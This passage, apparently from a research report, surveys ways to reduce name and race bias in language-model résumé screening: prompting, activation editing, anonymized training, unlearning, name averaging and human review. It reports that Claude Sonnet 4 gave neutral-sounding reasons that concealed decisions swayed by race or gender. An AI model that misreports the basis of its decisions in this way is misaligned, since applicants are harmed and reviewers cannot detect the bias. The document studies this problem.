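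Better prompts can help. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate the date limit and briefly recall relevant facts from before it. This raised GPT-4o's success rate on indirect questions from 50.5% to 66.4%. Asking it to think step by step instead lowered the rate to 25.1%. These rates aren't comparable with the earlier 19.2%, because the researchers selected and scored the questions differently. Before a model scores a file, an employer could have it restate a rule to use only that file, but this is an extrapolation from questions about dates.

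### Editing internal activity

Karvonen and Marks also tried a method that doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. At each point in a text, a model's internal activity is a long list of numbers. They averaged this activity over short invented scenarios about white people and over similar ones about Black people, then subtracted one average from the other, much as Fuentes and Mueller did for experts and beginners. After some rescaling, this difference is a direction that separates the two groups. They found a direction for gender in the same way.

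When the model then processed a résumé, they moved its activity to the midpoint between the groups:

edited activity = activity − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

They did this in every layer and at every token. The table shows the results with Meta's details in the prompt. Positive gaps favor Black candidates. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Race gap before and after (points) | Overall interview rate before and after | Change in MMLU score (points) |
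|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | +11.6, −0.6 | 39.7%, 32.9% | −0.10 |
| Gemma-2 27B | +2.1, −0.5 | 79.6%, 79.3% | −0.48 |
| Gemma-3 27B | +3.8, +0.5 | 83.1%, 86.7% | −1.11 |
| Gemma-3 12B | +10.3, +0.2 | 53.5%, 67.0% | −3.71 |

The edit also reduced bias when the only sign of race was an affiliation with a university such as Howard or Morehouse, which would remain if the applicant's name were removed. But it changed interview rates too. Karvonen and Marks attribute this mainly to the correction of bias, which can't fully explain the result for Gemma-3 12B, whose new rate of 67.0% was higher than its previous average for either race. An employer would need to recheck its cutoff after such an edit. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of most commercial models don't have.

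Editing a model along a direction for race would not remove what it has stored about one person. Suppose, to simplify, that a model's activity consists of just two numbers. The first tracks race and averages 6 for white names and 2 for Black names. The second tracks an association with fraud and is 0 for most names but 9 for a white applicant who shares his name with a convicted fraudster. The edit sets the first number to the midpoint, 4, so the activity for his name changes from (6, 9) to (4, 9). This hides his race but leaves the association with fraud unchanged. The direction is computed from averages over many people, which contain almost nothing about any one of them, so it can't isolate what the model has stored about him. Real models don't separate information this neatly, and an edit might weaken some individual associations by accident.

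Someone could look for a direction specific to one person. In the Mary Mallon experiment, copying activity from a misspelled name removed the effect of recognizing her. But the experimenter already knew which name to test, while an employer would have to find the problem names among thousands of applicants.

### Training on text without names

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, tried to prevent models from learning about named people and organizations. Before training, they used software to replace names with placeholders such as PERSON184, while keeping numbers and dates. A name kept the same placeholder within a document, but that placeholder could stand for somebody else in the next one, so the model couldn't connect facts about a person across documents. For comparison, they trained otherwise identical models on the original text.

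These are the results for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, after additional training for each test:

| Test | Trained with names | Trained without names |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from memory (SQuAD) | 33.4% | 1.8% |
| Answering questions from a supplied passage (SQuAD) | 55.9% | 59.8% |
| Detecting invented answers (HaluBench) | 64.3% | 74.7% |
| Common sense, average of three tests | 55.6% | 60.8% |

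The model lost nearly all its ability to answer from memory but got better at using the text it was given, which is what an employer wants from a screening tool. In a separate test with retrieved Wikipedia passages, a model trained without names also declined to answer more often, 19% of the time compared with 11%. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would probably do worse when nobody supplies the relevant facts.

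The method works poorly on a model that has already learned the names. When the researchers continued training an ordinary model on anonymized text, its accuracy from memory fell only from 34.1% to 28.5%. A developer would therefore have to train a new model from scratch. The largest model in the study had 3 billion parameters, and the largest training text had 20 billion tokens. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens, and the benefits might not carry over to that scale.

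The anonymization software also missed 10 to 13% of names, and it missed rare names more often. Cohen and colleagues expect this to matter little, because rare names account for a small share of what a model learns. But the gap could be serious in hiring. If a woman has an unusual surname and her only web coverage concerns a lawsuit, the software might leave her name in the training text. A simple classifier could still identify people and organizations from the model's internal activity 52.1% of the time, down from 78.4%. The researchers did not test whether their training reduced name effects in hiring or lending.

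### Unlearning a person

Unlearning tries to remove information from a model that already has it, for example after someone requests erasure under European law. As Staufer explains, developers start with a forget set, which contains the information to remove, and a retain set, which contains information to keep. The surest method is to retrain the model without the forget set, but this is very expensive for a large model. Most methods therefore adjust the existing model. A simple version continues training to make this quantity as small as possible:

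loss = average surprise on the retain set − λ × average surprise on the forget set

Ordinary training raises the probability a model assigns to its training text. The minus sign makes training lower that probability for the forget set, and λ controls how strongly. If λ is too small, the facts remain, and if it is too large, the model may lose unrelated abilities.

Some developers instead filter the model's output. This can stop a chatbot from repeating an accusation, but it doesn't change the model, so the accusation could still lower an applicant's score.

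The main benchmark for unlearning people is *RWKU* (2024), by Jin and colleagues. It covers 200 famous people and uses 13,131 probes to test whether a model has forgotten them, including prompts designed to get around the unlearning. As *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes, researchers also check whether the model still knows about related people and performs well on general tests, because a method could otherwise score well by damaging the whole model. That study removes knowledge of one person at a time. *RepSelect* (2026) removes knowledge of ten people together, then retrains the model on half the deleted passages to see whether the rest returns.

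This last check matters because later fine-tuning (additional training for a particular purpose) can bring back associations that a model no longer produces when asked. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Sleeping Secrets* that such associations recovered much less after explicit unlearning than after ordinary further training.

All of the benchmark's targets are celebrities, so success on it doesn't show that unlearning works for ordinary people. Before removing anything about ordinary people, a developer would have to find out what the model has stored about them, for example with WikiMem. Removing a celebrity such as the basketball player Michael Jordan to protect his namesakes would make a general-purpose model less useful to everyone who asked about him.

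RWKU's probes test whether a model can still produce facts about a person, not whether those facts affect its judgments. The experiments on dates show that a model prompted to forget a fact can stop stating it while the fact still affects its judgments. Unlearning may work better than a prompt because it changes the model itself, but a low score on direct questions isn't enough to show that it does.

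A direct test would measure the individual part of the name effect before and after unlearning. Suppose that before unlearning, a file scores 48 under the fraudster's name and averages 70 under obscure names. If the scores are 50 and 70 afterward, almost all of the effect remains, even if the model can no longer identify the fraudster. The tester should also check whether the model makes up a biography for the person, since unlearning may cause this.

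### Averaging over names

An employer can also leave the model alone and change how it uses the scores. One proposal is to score each file under several names and average the results. If k names include the applicant's own and the others are obscure names from the same group, averaging shrinks the individual part of the name effect to 1/k of its size. For the fraudster's namesake, whose file scored 48 under his own name, this gives:

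average = (48 + 68 + 69 + 70 + 71 + 72) ÷ 6 = 66.3

The penalty falls from 22 points to 3.7, and the applicant passes the cutoff of 65. Leaving out his own name would remove the penalty, but that is a form of anonymization.

To remove group effects as well, the employer would have to use the same mix of names for everyone. With one of the instructions that Karvonen and Marks tested, Mistral recommended interviewing 29.7% of candidates with white names and 44.1% of those with Black names. If every résumé were run under both sets of names, the average interview rate would be about 37% for both groups. This figure is a calculation rather than a test result, and it doesn't show whether 37% is the right standard. Averaging also multiplies the cost of screening and can't remove clues to identity in the rest of the file.

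### Reasons from the file and human review

If a model had to support each reason with a passage from the file, software could check that the passage exists. This would expose many invented or recalled facts, but it would not show whether the name changed how much weight the model gave to a genuine passage.

In their original prompt, Hoffstedde and colleagues had already told models to use only information in the profile and to cite the work history in their explanations, but women's names still scored higher. The models gave their scores first, so the explanations could not have influenced the scores. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, bias sometimes fell when models gave reasons before deciding, but it returned when the prompt called for only top candidates.

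Claude Sonnet 4 reached different decisions on 63 résumés depending on the race or gender signaled, but it gave neutral-looking reasons that never mentioned either. In one case, it used facts in the file to justify opposite decisions on the same résumé. It accepted Tamika Williams, citing her transferable military IT experience, and rejected Todd Baker, partly because he lacked experience at a modern technology company.

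Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo found in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) that neither asking for reasons nor adding a statement about fairness consistently reduced gender bias in older models such as GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2. Asking for reasons did make the models 15 to 40% less likely to hire candidates overall. Tan, Khoo and colleagues report in *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) that asking for explanations may increase bias when models assess anonymized résumés.

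Human review helps only if the reviewer can notice the error. A recruiter who checked Claude's explanation for Todd Baker against his résumé would find nothing false in it. Howell and colleagues cite a randomized trial at a machine-learning conference in which 27% of reviewers updated their reviews after receiving feedback from a language model. This suggests that people respond to such advice, but it doesn't show whether they reject it when it is wrong.

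It might be better for the recruiter to judge the file before seeing the model's score. Software could select files for this review by comparing the score under the applicant's own name with the average score under obscure names. This is also a proposal, but it could catch a consistent namesake error. In the invented example, the 22-point difference would send the applicant's file to a person.
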